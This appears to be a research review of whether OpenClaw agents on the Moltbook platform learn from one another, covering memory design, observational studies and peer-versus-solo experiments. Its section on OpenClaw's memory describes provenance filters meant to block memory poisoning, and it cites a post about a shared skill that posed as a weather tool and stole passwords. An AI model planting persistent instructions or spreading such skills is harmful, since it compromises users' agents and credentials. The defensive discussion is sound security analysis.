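Wilson and colleagues ran part of the missing experiment. They put thirteen agents on Moltbook for a week, one per condition, with about 400 sessions each. One agent kept the default configuration, four had different SOUL.md files, four ran on different models, and four had extra rules in AGENTS.md about how freely to act and whether to use memory.

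The identity file had a large effect on style. The default agent averaged 92 words per post or comment. Explainer, whose file had instructions to give complete explanations, averaged 261, and Oracle, whose file had instructions to prefer one precise sentence to a paragraph, averaged 9. Contrarian, whose file had instructions to disagree, used 33 contradicting phrases per 100 sentences, against 11 for the default agent. The four agents on other models averaged 96 to 216 words, while those with extra rules averaged 66 to 93.

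This supports the view that a short file can shape much of what an agent writes. But some of the results are close to simple obedience. Oracle's file forbade questions, for example, and Oracle asked none. The prompt that activated the personality agents also instructed them to engage in line with SOUL.md, which drew attention to the file. The default agent received the same prompt, so comparing it with the personality agents is fair. The other two groups received different prompts, so their differences from the default agent are harder to interpret.

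The memory conditions are more relevant to whether agents learn, but their results are inconsistent. Wilson and colleagues counted how many of Moltbook's communities each agent took part in.

| Communities joined | Memory allowed | Memory forbidden and files wiped |
|---|---|---|
| Told to act freely | 8 | 5 |
| Told to be cautious | 4 | 11 |

Wilson and colleagues suggest that the cautious agent without memory explored widely because it formed no habits. The agents told to act freely show the opposite pattern, and each condition had only one agent, so chance could account for both results. The memory wipe may also have been incomplete. It removed files, but OpenClaw kept a running session for each agent, so earlier posts could have remained in the context.

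Wilson and colleagues did not measure whether agents took anything from their peers. A strong effect of the identity file does not imply a weak effect of posts, since both could shape the same reply. The agents' shared instructions for each session ended with a step headed "Update memory", which required each agent to save only the time of its latest visit to Moltbook. Agents could also save what they had read, but they were not instructed to.

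### OpenClaw's memory since February 2026

OpenClaw has since moved most long-term memory work to a scheduled background process called dreaming. An undated OpenClaw page describes an earlier stage when dreaming was off unless the user enabled it. It was on by default by late July 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Memory architecture*.

Dreaming processes daily notes and session transcripts. Fixed rules score each candidate entry on signals such as how often searches have retrieved it and how many days it has come up on. A language model then merges the candidates that pass into MEMORY.md, combining duplicates and retiring outdated entries. A note reaches the long-term file because it proved useful repeatedly, even if the agent did not recognise its importance at the time.

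Whether a Moltbook post reaches MEMORY.md automatically depends more on its source than on its score. The software labels each indexed passage as coming from the owner, the agent, an untrusted source or the system, and it stores the label outside the text, where the passage cannot alter it. Before dreaming calls the model, it drops every passage labeled as untrusted or system. It also excludes material from heartbeats and other timed sessions. A post that an agent reads during a heartbeat would therefore have to get past both filters to reach MEMORY.md automatically.

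In July, if the owner asked the agent to read a web page, the software still treated whatever the agent then wrote about that page as coming from the owner's conversation. By late October 2026, according to OpenClaw's current *Memory architecture*, the software treated everything the agent wrote in that turn after reading the page as untrusted. This rule applies only to tools that declare that their results come from the network.

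These barriers are meant to prevent memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants an instruction once and the agent's software keeps reloading it. Because they filter material by its origin, they exclude a peer's correct tips as well as malicious ones. OpenClaw's designers have given up some possible learning from strangers on this automatic route in exchange for security.

As of late October, an agent could still store untrusted text and find it again with an explicit search, which returned it with a warning about its source. The September version of OpenClaw's *Provenance* adds that the exclusions do not stop tools with the right access from writing to files directly. According to the November version of OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the default instructions still encourage agents to record lasting facts as they work, although the heartbeat prompt no longer includes memory upkeep. It therefore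 seems that the later design also does not save Moltbook posts automatically but still lets agents save them on purpose.

A saved note must then win a place in the context. OpenClaw ranks search results by a product:

score = relevance × 2^(−age in days / 30) × importance

Relevance combines similarity of meaning with matching words, and importance comes from an optional rating the writer gives the note when saving it. If two notes are equally relevant and important, one that is 60 days old scores a quarter as much as a new one. An old tip can therefore remain on disk but never reach the model because newer notes rank above it. Curated entries, unlike daily notes, can also be retrieved through trigger phrases, which their writer attaches to bring them back when a similar message arrives.

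Forgetting is also gradual. If MEMORY.md grows too long, the software keeps the whole file but loads a shortened copy. A deletion command removes entries it can trace to selected sessions, along with their index records and backups. OpenClaw acknowledges that the command does not reliably remove paraphrases, direct edits, the original transcripts or copies held by other agents, so running it is not enough to produce an agent with blank memory for an experiment.

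### Designs that keep what others say

Other systems store social content automatically. The best-known early example is Generative Agents, a simulated town with 25 inhabitants that Park and colleagues built in 2023. The software recorded each inhabitant's observations, including what others said to it, in a memory stream, so the inhabitant did not have to decide which remarks to save. To choose what to load into the context, the software ranked entries by recency, importance and relevance, using a language model to rate importance. In a separate step called reflection, the model drew general conclusions from stored entries and added them to the stream, citing the entries as evidence.

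A neighbour's remark could return on a later day, either as an entry or as part of a conclusion. Wilson and colleagues report that rumours and relationships in the town arose mainly from memory and reflection, and less from the inhabitants' initial descriptions. The town was a closed simulation that used a model of that period. An agent that passes on a rumour has kept a piece of information but has not necessarily become better at anything. OpenClaw cites this work as a source for its own method of ranking and consolidating notes. The main difference between the two designs is that the town's software recorded other agents' words in memory automatically, while OpenClaw's dreaming excludes them.

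In *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory*, Hassell, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a narrower design, in which one model solved problems and a second model criticised its answers. The critic had the correct answer and wrote both an explanation and a more general lesson. The researchers stored these critiques as a summary of them all and as individual cases. The software added the summary to every prompt and retrieved the five cases most similar to the new question.

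Storing individual cases gave two OpenAI models higher accuracy than storing the summary in 12 of 14 comparisons. A general lesson is therefore not always more useful to store, perhaps because a summary of many critiques tends to become vague. Critiques from another model sometimes helped considerably. When Llama 4 Scout had to identify which of two papers a medical article cited, it was right 70% of the time with stored questions and correct answers, 83% with its own critiques added, and 91% with critiques from GPT-4o-mini. But when Llama 4 Scout predicted a user's taste in video games, critiques from o4-mini lowered its accuracy from 61% to 47%. The critic knew the answers, so it was more like a teacher than a peer, but the experiment shows that another model's stored critiques can help or harm performance on new questions.

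Skill files preserve a peer's influence less visibly. If an OpenClaw agent follows its default instructions and records a peer's lesson in a skill file, the file may contain only a changed step in a procedure, with no mention of the peer. Anyone who copies the file then passes the change on to agents that never saw the peer's message.

Copying can spread harmful changes just as easily. Dube and colleagues reproduce a Moltbook post of 30 January 2026 in which an agent claims that a scan of 286 shared skills found one that posed as a weather tool and stole passwords and keys. They quote the post only as an example of what agents write, but it illustrates why a search for retained effects has to include the skill folder, because an agent with empty notes would still follow whatever procedure a skill file contained.

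## What observation of agents on Moltbook shows

Inspecting OpenClaw's software cannot show how often agents choose to save what they read on Moltbook, so researchers have looked for signs of learning in what agents write. Moltbook's public record contains the timestamped posts, comments and votes of tens of thousands of agents, but not their memory files or context windows. Researchers can see that an agent's writing changed after it commented on a peer's post, but have to infer why.

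### A short boom

Moltbook is a Reddit-style platform where agents post in topic communities called submolts. It opened in late January 2026. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports more than 150,000 registered agents within 72 hours and nearly 43,000 posts a day by 31 January. Some agents debated whether they were conscious, and others founded a religion based on crustaceans. Researchers at the security firm Wiz then found that anyone could access the platform's database. The data showed that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed, and the flaw also let people post as any agent. The platform went offline for about 44 hours at the start of February, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand.

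Most early agents soon stopped posting. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days. Of the 53,809 agents with at least five posts or comments, 92.7% had stopped at least two days before the end of that period. But agents were still posting in early May, when the archive used in *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reached 3.1 million posts.

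### Posts that resemble teaching

The case for peer learning comes mainly from posts in which agents explain how to do something. For *When AI Agents Teach Each Other*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) collected 68,228 posts from Moltbook's first 12 days. Removing automated spam, most of it about minting cryptocurrency tokens, left 28,683 posts by 4,217 agents.

One of the most discussed posts on Moltbook was a tutorial titled "Built an email-to-podcast skill today", in which an agent that works for a family doctor described turning a daily medical newsletter into audio for the doctor's commute. It drew about 74,000 comments. Posts about practical skills averaged 181 comments, compared with 44 for posts about theory and 51 for the rest.

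Two raters also classified 138 comments from five threads. Of these, 22% confirmed the value of a post, 18% extended its idea and 12% described applying it. In one thread, an agent explained smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) as databases with permissions, and another replied that it treated outside services the same way. One comment in the "application" group read "Saving this to my local learnings". But a language model can write this without saving anything, and the study did not include the agents' files.

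Chen and colleagues' subtitle describes discourse patterns "resembling" peer learning. They separate three levels: exchanges that look like peer learning, changes in behaviour such as saving information to memory, and genuine understanding. They place their study at the first level and make no claim about the third. They see some evidence for the second in agents that refer to earlier posts, though such an agent may have saved the post to memory or may have just found it again on the site.

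The large comment counts may overstate how much interest the posts attracted. According to Ning Li, four accounts wrote 32% of all comments on Moltbook during its first two weeks, often within a second of one another, so 74,000 comments need not mean thousands of interested readers. The podcast tutorial alone received nearly a quarter of the comments on practical posts, while the median post in Chen and colleagues' data received three comments.

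The same team studied 231,080 posts and 1.55 million comments in a follow-up, *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). They found that 93% of comments responded directly to a post and 7% to another comment. The true share of direct responses may be lower on busy posts, because the researchers could retrieve only the first 100 comments on each. Average comments per post fell from 31.7 before 7 February to 1.7 in the week from 10 February. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot measure whether agents learn from Moltbook, although their introduction presents it as part of a new form of learning "happening at massive scale".

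### Three tests for change in individual agents

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for change in the agents themselves. Their data cover 290,251 posts by 38,830 agents up to 8 February. They used a small language model to turn each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have little in common. The average of several posts' embeddings, called their centroid, represents roughly what the posts are about.

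Their first test compares the first and second halves of an agent's posting history, for every agent with at least ten posts:

drift = 1 − similarity of the early centroid and the late centroid

The agents drifted, but Li, Li and Zhou describe the drift as generally modest. It showed no social pattern. The agents did not drift in a common direction and were as likely to move away from the centroid of all Moltbook posts as toward it.

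Drift was smaller in agents that posted more, which Li, Li and Zhou interpret as a sign that active agents settle early into a persona. The averaging could produce the same result. Suppose an agent never changes, and any two of its posts have a similarity of 0.3 (an invented figure). If each half of its history contains n posts, its expected drift is about

(1 − 0.3) / (1 + 0.3 × (n − 1))

This gives a drift of 0.32 for an agent with five posts in each half and 0.04 for one with fifty, although neither has changed. Li, Li and Zhou acknowledge that small samples may explain the larger drift of less active agents. Splitting each agent's posts at random, as well as by date, would have shown how much drift to expect from chance.

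The second test asks whether agents move toward what their peers reward. Li, Li and Zhou took ten consecutive posts by an agent and found the centroids of the three with the highest scores (upvotes minus downvotes) and the three with the lowest. They then measured how the agent's next ten posts compared with the first ten:

net progress = change in distance from the low-scoring posts − change in distance from the high-scoring posts

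A positive value means the agent moved toward its popular posts and away from its unpopular ones. To see what the measure gives when scores carry no information, the researchers shuffled the scores among the ten posts and repeated the calculation. The real and shuffled results both centred on zero and overlapped almost completely.

The third test comes closest to the question of whether one agent learns from another. For each comment, it compares the commenter's 20 posts before that moment with the 20 after it:

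influence = average similarity of the later posts to the commented post − average similarity of the earlier posts to it

Moltbook as a whole may shift toward a subject on a given day, so Li, Li and Zhou also ran the calculation with random same-day posts that the agent had not commented on. Both sets of results again centred on zero and largely overlapped. Replacing embeddings with counts of short word sequences, which are more sensitive to style, did not change the outcome of the second or third test. Li, Li and Zhou call these findings "interaction without influence".

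They also tested what agents knew about their peers by publishing 45 posts that asked for recommendations of influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received valid references to other accounts or posts. The lack of comments on the other 30 is weak evidence about memory, since 59.6% of all posts in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data received none. The invalid references are better evidence that agents had no shared knowledge of prominent members.

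### What the tests could miss

An embedding mainly records a text's subject. If an agent that often writes about damaged files learned from a peer how to repair them and kept writing about them, its embeddings would hardly change, although it had gained a skill. The skill might not appear on Moltbook at all, because many of these agents also work as personal assistants or programmers and would use it in that work. The embedding model also reads only the first 256 tokens of a text, as Dube and colleagues point out. Most posts are shorter than that, but the model would not read the later steps of a long tutorial.

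A few agents could learn without noticeably changing the average. If 2% of agents moved by 0.1 toward a post and the rest did not move, the average change would be 0.002, and a graph of all agents would still centre on zero.

The windows also limit the test to unusually active accounts. Comparing 20 posts before a comment with 20 after it requires an agent with at least 40 posts, while the average author in this dataset wrote seven or eight. These active accounts may respond to peers differently from the rest. The data also cover only 12 days, so the test could not detect a change that takes weeks.

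The third test may underestimate influence, because an agent is likely to comment on posts about subjects it is already writing about. Its posts before the comment would then resemble the post it commented on, and its later posts would normally resemble it less as the agent moved on to other subjects. A small influence could cancel this decline and leave no visible change. The comparison with random posts does not correct for this, because the agent did not choose them.

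The weakness of the second test is that votes gave agents little to learn from. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that over 40 days 53.9% of posts received no upvotes, so the "highest" and "lowest" posts in a group of ten must often have been tied. The length of a post and the presence of a link had almost no relation to its votes. Li, Han and colleagues found that posts closer in meaning to the rest of their community scored higher, but only slightly. By their figures, a 0.1 increase in similarity goes with an increase of about 3% in one plus the score. Even an agent that adapted perfectly to such a signal would barely change its posts. In its survey of earlier work, *The Moltbook Files* (2026) states the opposite result, that agents "shift content toward upvoted patterns". Such a shift could come from individual agents following votes, but it could also appear if agents with unpopular posts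 stopped posting, or if agents echoed the popular posts at the top of the feed.

The null results are therefore evidence against a strong and widespread tendency among active agents to write about whatever their peers write about or reward. They are much weaker evidence about whether a few agents saved a useful method.

### Whether the agents had any memory

Li, Li and Zhou attribute the lack of stable influence to the absence of a "shared social memory". Yet a table in their paper lists Moltbook as having memory at the level of individual agents, and Generative Agents, the simulated town of 2023, as lacking it. Li, Han and colleagues, by contrast, write that Moltbook's agents lack the kind of autobiographical memory that the town's inhabitants had, and Zerhoudi and colleagues write that Moltbook's agents have no persistent memory across sessions.

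OpenClaw's design resolves most of this conflict. Its agents have memory files, but posts do not enter them automatically, so the tick in the table does not mean that agents kept what they read. The table's entry for the simulated town is a mistake, because the town's inhabitants did have stored memories. The meaning of the three tests depends on whether the agents on Moltbook saved what they read. If most agents had saved the posts they commented on and still hadn't changed, the result would suggest that stored messages have little effect. If few agents saved anything, we would expect a result near zero whatever effect stored messages have.

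### Similar agents and shared input

A positive result would also have been hard to interpret. In 1993 the economist Charles Manski listed three reasons why members of a group may behave alike. They may respond to one another's behaviour, they may respond to fixed characteristics of the group, or they may have similar characteristics and circumstances. Only the first involves one member's behaviour changing another's. He compared telling them apart to watching a person and their reflection move together and trying to work out which causes the other's movement.

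Similar individuals also tend to seek each other out, which is called homophily. Li, Han and colleagues cite a proof by Shalizi and Thomas (2011) that observational studies generally cannot separate homophily from contagion. For example, suppose two agents comment on each other's posts because both have identity files that direct them to write about computer security. When a new vulnerability becomes public, the first agent writes about it on Monday and the second on Tuesday. The first agent's post predicts the second's, but only because it reveals an interest that both already had. Comparing the second agent with its own past doesn't fully solve the problem, because its past posts are an imperfect guide to that interest.

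An agent's hidden trait is partly a text file. A researcher with access to every agent's identity file and model could therefore match agents far more closely than sociologists can match people, whose hidden traits may be impossible to measure. Moltbook's public record does not include the identity files.

Shared input is an even more direct source of false positives, because the platform supplies the same instructions to its agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and found six changes during the 40 days they studied. Posting limits and content filters had immediate effects. General advice, such as to upvote good posts, had little effect until it became an explicit step in the agents' checklist. The daily number of posts halved after Moltbook redesigned the heartbeat instructions at the start of March. Someone who saw only the posts might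 have concluded that restraint had spread from agent to agent. Attributing the drop to the redesign still requires some caution, because no group of agents kept the old file for comparison.

Dube and colleagues argue that agents that read overlapping feeds produce overlapping text without teaching one another, and they use this to explain a supposed convergence in vocabulary. The argument is sound, but they credit the finding of convergence to Li, Li and Zhou, who report the opposite. Li, Li and Zhou counted the word sequences that appeared for the first time each day and those that appeared for the last time. Neither rate fell toward zero, which they describe as persistent turnover.

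The average content of a day's posts did stabilize. After the first few days, the centroids of different days were almost identical, while individual posts remained as different from each other as before. The average of thousands of posts will be stable whenever the mix of subjects is stable, even if no agent's posts have become more like another's. The evidence for turnover is also limited, because new word sequences appear in almost any growing collection of text, and some that seemed to disappear may have returned after 8 February. But this evidence does not support the claim that vocabulary converged.

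### What the comments contain

Dube and colleagues also examined whether comments engage with the posts above them. They analysed 361,605 posts and 2.8 million comments from 23 days and classified 47.9% of the comments as low in substance. These include greetings, acknowledgements, promotional or automated messages, and "default-mode completions", their term for likely continuations that respond to a post without adding information. Another 14.4% had no assigned topic, and the paper combines the two groups for a total of 62.3%.

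That total is probably too high. The 14.4% amounts to 408,466 comments, exactly the number that the paper's language filter classified as not English. The topic analysis covered only English text, so these comments seem to have no topic because the analysis excluded them. Among English comments, 56.0% are low in substance, compared with 5.9% of English posts, so the contrast between posts and comments remains large. Dube and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not check their automatic detection of low-substance text against human judgement.

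Zerhoudi and colleagues reach a similar view of the comments using a different method, a model trained to recognise arguments. They found that 64.6% of comments neither supported, opposed nor rephrased the post they answered, and that 91.4% of authors whose posts received comments never commented in their own threads. Half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds of the post. They treat this speed as a sign that agents comment automatically without reading, but a language model can read a post and answer it in seconds. With thousands of agents waking at different times, one will often wake soon after a new post appears.

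Dube and colleagues conclude that apparent peer learning may be "short-horizon contextual conditioning", meaning that agents are responding to the text currently in their context. This would explain why Chen and colleagues found many comments that validate or extend an idea but no lasting change in the agents that wrote them. It also fits the design of the software and the third test, in which no influence was detected.

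However, the comment statistics only weakly support it, because a comment shows how an agent responded at one moment, while learning depends on what the agent does later. One agent could write "Great post!" and save the post to its notes, while another could write a detailed analysis and keep nothing. Dube and colleagues partly accept this point, writing that their data cannot show whether the remaining 37.7% of comments contain lasting peer learning or only better completions. The same uncertainty applies to the comments they classed as low in substance.

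### People behind the accounts

All of these studies treat an account's posts as the work of an agent, but people can also influence them. An owner may tell an agent what to post, edit its identity file or, while the security flaw was open, post in its name. Ning Li tried to estimate how common this was from the timing of posts. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, whereas a person's prompts would make the intervals irregular. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

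coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the intervals between posts / average interval

Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts in two weeks, Ning Li classifies the 15.3% with a value below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with a value above 1.0 as human-influenced. The other 29.9% fell in between. Dube and colleagues quote the 54.8% as a share of Moltbook's agents, but the classified accounts are only about 18% of the 55,932 in the study.

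Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand after the shutdown in early February, which made it possible to check the method. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests that accounts with irregular timing had more attentive owners, but it doesn't show that those owners chose what their agents wrote. Two other possible signs of human involvement, promotional language and features of the owner's X account, were not significantly related to timing.

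Irregular timing can also come from software. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents that were still running in March and found irregular timing in 99 of them. Many acted in bursts, with less than a second between actions, followed by long pauses, which suggests scripts. They therefore treat irregularity as a sign of automation, while Ning Li treats it as a sign of human involvement, although their values are not directly comparable with his because they included comments as well as posts. Chen and colleagues used posting patterns and profile statements to estimate that people partly steered 15–20% of active posters. Because researchers disagree about what irregular timing shows, the true share of human-steered posters is unknown, but it seems too large to ignore.

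Ning Li's results are more convincing for the posts that made Moltbook famous. Li traced six viral phenomena, including claims of consciousness and the crustacean religion, to the accounts that started them, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

Learning between agents is difficult to study on Moltbook because information can pass from one agent to another through a person. Suppose an owner reads a clever method in another agent's post and adds it to their own agent's instructions. The post has permanently changed the agent's behaviour, but the agent took no part in selecting or storing the information. In the public record, this would look the same as an agent saving the method itself.

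### Longer records

The tests by Li, Li and Zhou end after 12 days, so slower adaptation could have appeared later. Li, Han and colleagues followed 42 communities for 100 days, from 27 January to 6 May. On average, posts within a community became slightly more alike, while posts drawn from all the communities became less alike. The communities varied a good deal, with 12 converging significantly and 8 diverging. The difference in word use between pairs of communities grew by about a third.

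If agents had learned their community's way of writing, those that stayed longest should have moved toward it. Li, Han and colleagues found no such movement among long-standing members, and they attribute the growing differences to which agents joined and which stayed. This extends the earlier null result from days to months. But both studies used the same embedding model, so this one still would not detect a skill that left an agent's choice of subjects unchanged.

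Li, Han and colleagues compared each newcomer's first post with the centroid of the community it had joined and with that of another community chosen at random. First posts were closer to the community the agent had joined, which they take to mean that agents choose communities that already suit them. But a first post in a cryptocurrency community will resemble other posts there simply because it is about cryptocurrency. The newcomer may also have read several of the community's posts in the same session before writing its own, so some of its apparent fit could be in-context conditioning.

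Later work looks at the content of the whole feed rather than at individual agents. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (August 2026) samples Moltbook's feed repeatedly and compares posts of different ages within each sample. It describes a population in which no experimenter controls the membership, prompts, goals or exposure to posts. Repeated sampling can show when the feed's content changes, but to find out whether a particular post changed a particular agent, a researcher would have to choose at random which agents read it.

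## Experiments that compare agents with peers to agents alone

Unlike observers of Moltbook, experimenters can stop an agent from reading its peers' posts. In the simplest design, some agents see their peers' results while control agents built on the same models do the same tasks alone. The comparison is fair only if both groups get the same amount of practice.

### Improvement without peers

Agents improve with repeated attempts even when they have nobody to learn from. In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) had single agents revise their own skill files using feedback on 100 training examples from IFBench, a test in which each answer must satisfy several constraints that a program can check. On 200 new examples, both models gave fully correct answers about six percentage points more often with a revised file than with an unrevised one. GPT-OSS-120B rose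 from 62.6% to 68.4%, and GLM-5.3-Flash from 54.0% to 60.2%.

An agent working alone as a control needs as many attempts as the agents with peers. Agents with peers also use tokens to read each other's work and consider whom to copy, and matching token use accounts for this. Ten agents that share their results search more widely than one agent, so they should be compared with ten agents that work separately.

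In an early study of language models from 2023, Mohtashami and colleagues used the term "social learning" for an arrangement in which teacher models wrote instructions or invented examples to help a student model with a task. They compared the student's results with those from the original examples to measure how much useful information the teachers' text carried. The student's improvement was an immediate effect of having that text in its prompt.

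### The ghost control

A solo control can show that peers made a difference, but not why. A peer provides information, but its mere presence can also change behaviour, an effect called social facilitation. Animal researchers separate these two effects with a ghost control, in which the observer sees the apparatus move as if by itself. They have used the method since the 1970s, although the name dates from 2002.

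In *Dissecting the mechanisms of squirrel monkey (Saimiri boliviensis) social learning*, Hopper, Holmes and colleagues (2013) used a box with a door that slid left or right to uncover a mealworm. They trained one monkey in each of two groups to push the door in a particular direction and let the others watch. Other monkeys got the box without a trained demonstrator. In the ghost control, a monkey sat alone while the researchers moved the door with fishing line.

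| Condition | Monkeys that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Group with a trained demonstrator | 67% |
| Group without a demonstrator | 54% |
| Pair without a demonstrator | 28% |
| Alone, after seeing the door move by itself | None of 8 |

More than half the monkeys in the group without a demonstrator solved the task at least once, so success alone is weak evidence that a monkey learned from the demonstrator. The direction of the push is better evidence, because the observers favoured the direction they had seen. The monkeys in the ghost condition had neither a demonstrator nor company, and either absence could explain their failure. *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings* raises this objection to ghost controls in general and adds that observers cannot infer anyone's goal from a door that moves by itself. Even so, children as young as 17 months learn from ghost displays, according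 to *The Ghosts in the Computer*.

*A novel paradigm for observational learning in rats* describes a control in which the observer still had a companion but no skilled behaviour to watch. The observer watched an untrained rat while a program ran the lights and rewards in the correct order, regardless of what that rat did. The researchers tested observers 24 hours after the last session, so the test measured what the rats had retained.

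A ghost control should be easier to build for language-model agents, because a peer's message is already text. An experimenter could present the same text as an unsigned entry in a manual. If agents did equally well with the manual entry, the benefit would come from the text's content rather than its attribution to a peer. The agents would still have learned socially in Heyes's broad sense if a peer had written the text.

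Jha and colleagues, *SAGE* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) and *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (Hwang, Choi and Lee, 2026) all compared agents that had peers with agents that had none, but none of the three included a ghost control. The relabelling test in *Who Convinced Whom?*, which presented a peer's text as the agent's own, follows similar logic but measured only immediate influence.

The closest thing to a ghost control is a side experiment by Jha and colleagues, in which agents scheduled jobs using eight written procedures. At first, solo agents had only their initial procedure, while agents with peers could copy better ones, and the agents with peers did better. The researchers then let all agents acquire any of the eight procedures independently. Most of the advantage disappeared, which suggests that peers had helped mainly by providing access to the procedures. A full ghost control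 would also have shown the solo agents which procedure another agent had just used.

### Public histories in SAGE

Pan and colleagues built agents on five models: DeepSeek-V3.2, Doubao, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.5. In the social condition, each agent could read records of what all five had done in earlier rounds. In the solo condition, each agent had the same number of attempts but could read only its own records. The three tasks were a trading game, a machine-learning research project and the board game Splendor.

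The trading game, DrugWars, lasts 30 days. Each agent starts with $5,000 in cash and $5,000 of debt, and trades six goods in six places. Its score is its final cash minus its debt. All agents in a round face the same prices and events, so none has better market luck. The rules also contain regularities that an agent could find in a log. Prices on any given day are the same in all six places, so moving goods can bring a profit only by letting a day pass. Debt grows by 4% a day while savings earn 3%, so an agent in debt loses money by keeping cash in the bank.

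DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 did better in this game with the public histories, but Kimi-K2.5 did worse. Across the tasks, Pan and colleagues found that the strongest agent did no better with peers than alone, while some agents that had stopped improving alone made large gains with peers. This would make sense if peers' records help only when they contain something better than the agent's own methods.

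No model clearly gained in the research task. This is weak evidence against a benefit, because the budget allowed only one task and five repeats of the social condition. Also, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi-K2.5 judged the work, and some of the competing agents were built on these two models.

Pan and colleagues also varied the form of the histories that agents received. Filtered records and summaries of lessons often worked better than raw logs, and the researchers conclude that gains depend more on abstraction than on the amount of material. However, GPT-5.4 wrote the summaries for DrugWars, and the agents that received them saw nothing else from earlier rounds, so a weaker model received a stronger model's analysis as well as a shorter text. Giving each solo agent a GPT-5.4 summary of its own history would show how much of the benefit came from the summariser.

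In the comparison of formats, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 8.7 with the full history and 15.5 with no history. The length of the logs may have contributed. The software began trimming DeepSeek's context at 96,000 tokens, compared with 224,000 for three of the other models and about a million for Gemini. The result also makes DeepSeek's gain from peers in the main comparison harder to interpret. DeepSeek did better there with public histories than with its own, but reading its own history may have lowered its score, so the gain doesn't mean that it would have beaten an agent that read nothing. Testing that would require a third group without any history in the main experiment.

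In Splendor, an agent with records of earlier games may learn to play better against anyone, or it may learn the habits of a particular opponent. Pan and colleagues tested for the second by swapping the models behind the players. If an agent's improvement depended on knowing how one opponent plays, it should shrink when a different model takes that opponent's place. They conclude that agents improved generally and did not develop strategies against specific opponents. These agents could learn about an opponent only from the game records, whereas Chu and colleagues' agents used saved statistics to choose whom to consult.

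The test could easily have missed a small amount of such knowledge. Each pair of players played three games per round, or 48 over the 16 rounds of the main schedule. Even if those games were independent, a win rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

SAGE also does not show that any improvement lasted, because the agents could consult the histories again before each round. Testing whether an improvement lasted would require a final round without the peers' histories or any record derived from them, except what the agents had saved for themselves.

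### Advantage at equal cost

The experiments by Jha and colleagues avoid part of this problem because agents can keep what they copy. Each agent works for its own reward. In every round, it may search for a better skill, observe the skill a peer just used, or do neither. It then uses one of its saved skills on a task. All of these steps use tokens from a single budget.

The researchers write J for a population's performance, meaning the average expected reward of the skills its agents are using. C is the number of tokens that all its agents have spent so far. The social advantage at matched cost is

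ΔJ(C) = J(with peers, at cost C) − J(alone, at cost C)

The solo population has the same number of agents, with observation switched off. In the social population, C counts the search that produced each copied skill once, then adds a usually much smaller amount each time an agent copies the skill. The two populations in a pair rarely finish with the same C, so the researchers took the lower of the two final totals and estimated each population's performance at that point by interpolation.

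They use this measure to separate effective learning from merely efficient learning. In their example, one student works alone and scores 80% after five hours and 82% after ten. Another learns from a friend, scores 80% after five hours and stops. The second student gains 16 points per hour and the first 8.2, which makes learning from a friend look almost twice as efficient. But both students had scored 80% at five hours, so the friend didn't improve the result of five hours of study. A population with peers can likewise raise its reward per token just by stopping its search early.

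### Copying in a game with 25 options

Jha and colleagues first used a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, without knowing their average payoffs. Each pull of an arm earns a payoff that varies randomly around that arm's average. Ten agents played for 100 rounds with 25 arms. Agents with peers could look at one peer's latest arm and payoff before pulling. In each round, an agent had 4,096 tokens for all its reasoning and earned nothing if it ran out before pulling.

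To check that peers' choices contained useful information, the researchers ran simple algorithms in place of language models. The solo algorithm follows a rule called the upper confidence bound. In its standard form, it pulls the arm with the highest value of

average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of pulls so far and n is the number of times the agent has tried that arm. The second term favours arms that the agent knows little about. The social version applies a similar rule twice, first to decide whether to consult a peer and which one, and then to choose an arm. Over 100 rounds it earned 25.7 more per agent than the solo version, with a standard error of 2.9, mainly because it found good arms sooner.

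The three language models did not show a comparable benefit. In the table, the figures after ± are standard errors over eight sets of payoffs.

| Model | Social advantage per round at equal tokens | Change in total reward with peers | Change in reward per token with peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +0.14 ± 0.33 | +1.5% | −29.6% |
| Ministral-3-14B | +0.37 ± 0.34 | +4.0% | −41.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.24 ± 0.45 | −20.7% | −51.9% |

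After correction for multiple comparisons, only GPT-OSS's fall in reward per token was statistically significant. The other figures are compatible with small gains or losses.

The agents failed even though they mostly copied good choices. When a GPT-OSS agent pulled a copied arm and had also found arms of its own, the copied arm had a higher average payoff than the best arm it had found itself in 93.2% of cases. But the population soon concentrated on a few arms and tried far fewer others than the solo population did. Some agents also spent too long deciding. Qwen's agents completed a pull in 98.1% of rounds when alone but in only 81.0% when they had peers to consider.

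The anthropologist Alan Rogers described a related problem in 1988. Suppose that an individual who searches alone finds a behaviour worth b but loses c in the search, for a net gain of b − c. A copier avoids this loss, but the behaviour it copies may be out of date. If q is the chance that the copied behaviour still works, a copier gains b × q on average. When copiers are rare, q is high and copiers gain more than searchers. As copying spreads, fewer individuals check the environment, and q falls. Copying stops spreading when b × q = b − c, at which point everyone gains what they would have gained in a population without copying.

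The payoffs in Jha and colleagues' main bandit never change, so copied information does not go out of date as it does in Rogers's model. The problem with copying there is that some good arms go untried. In both cases, an individual can benefit from copying while the group does not. An experiment that gives one agent access to peers can therefore show a clear benefit even if giving every agent access would not help.

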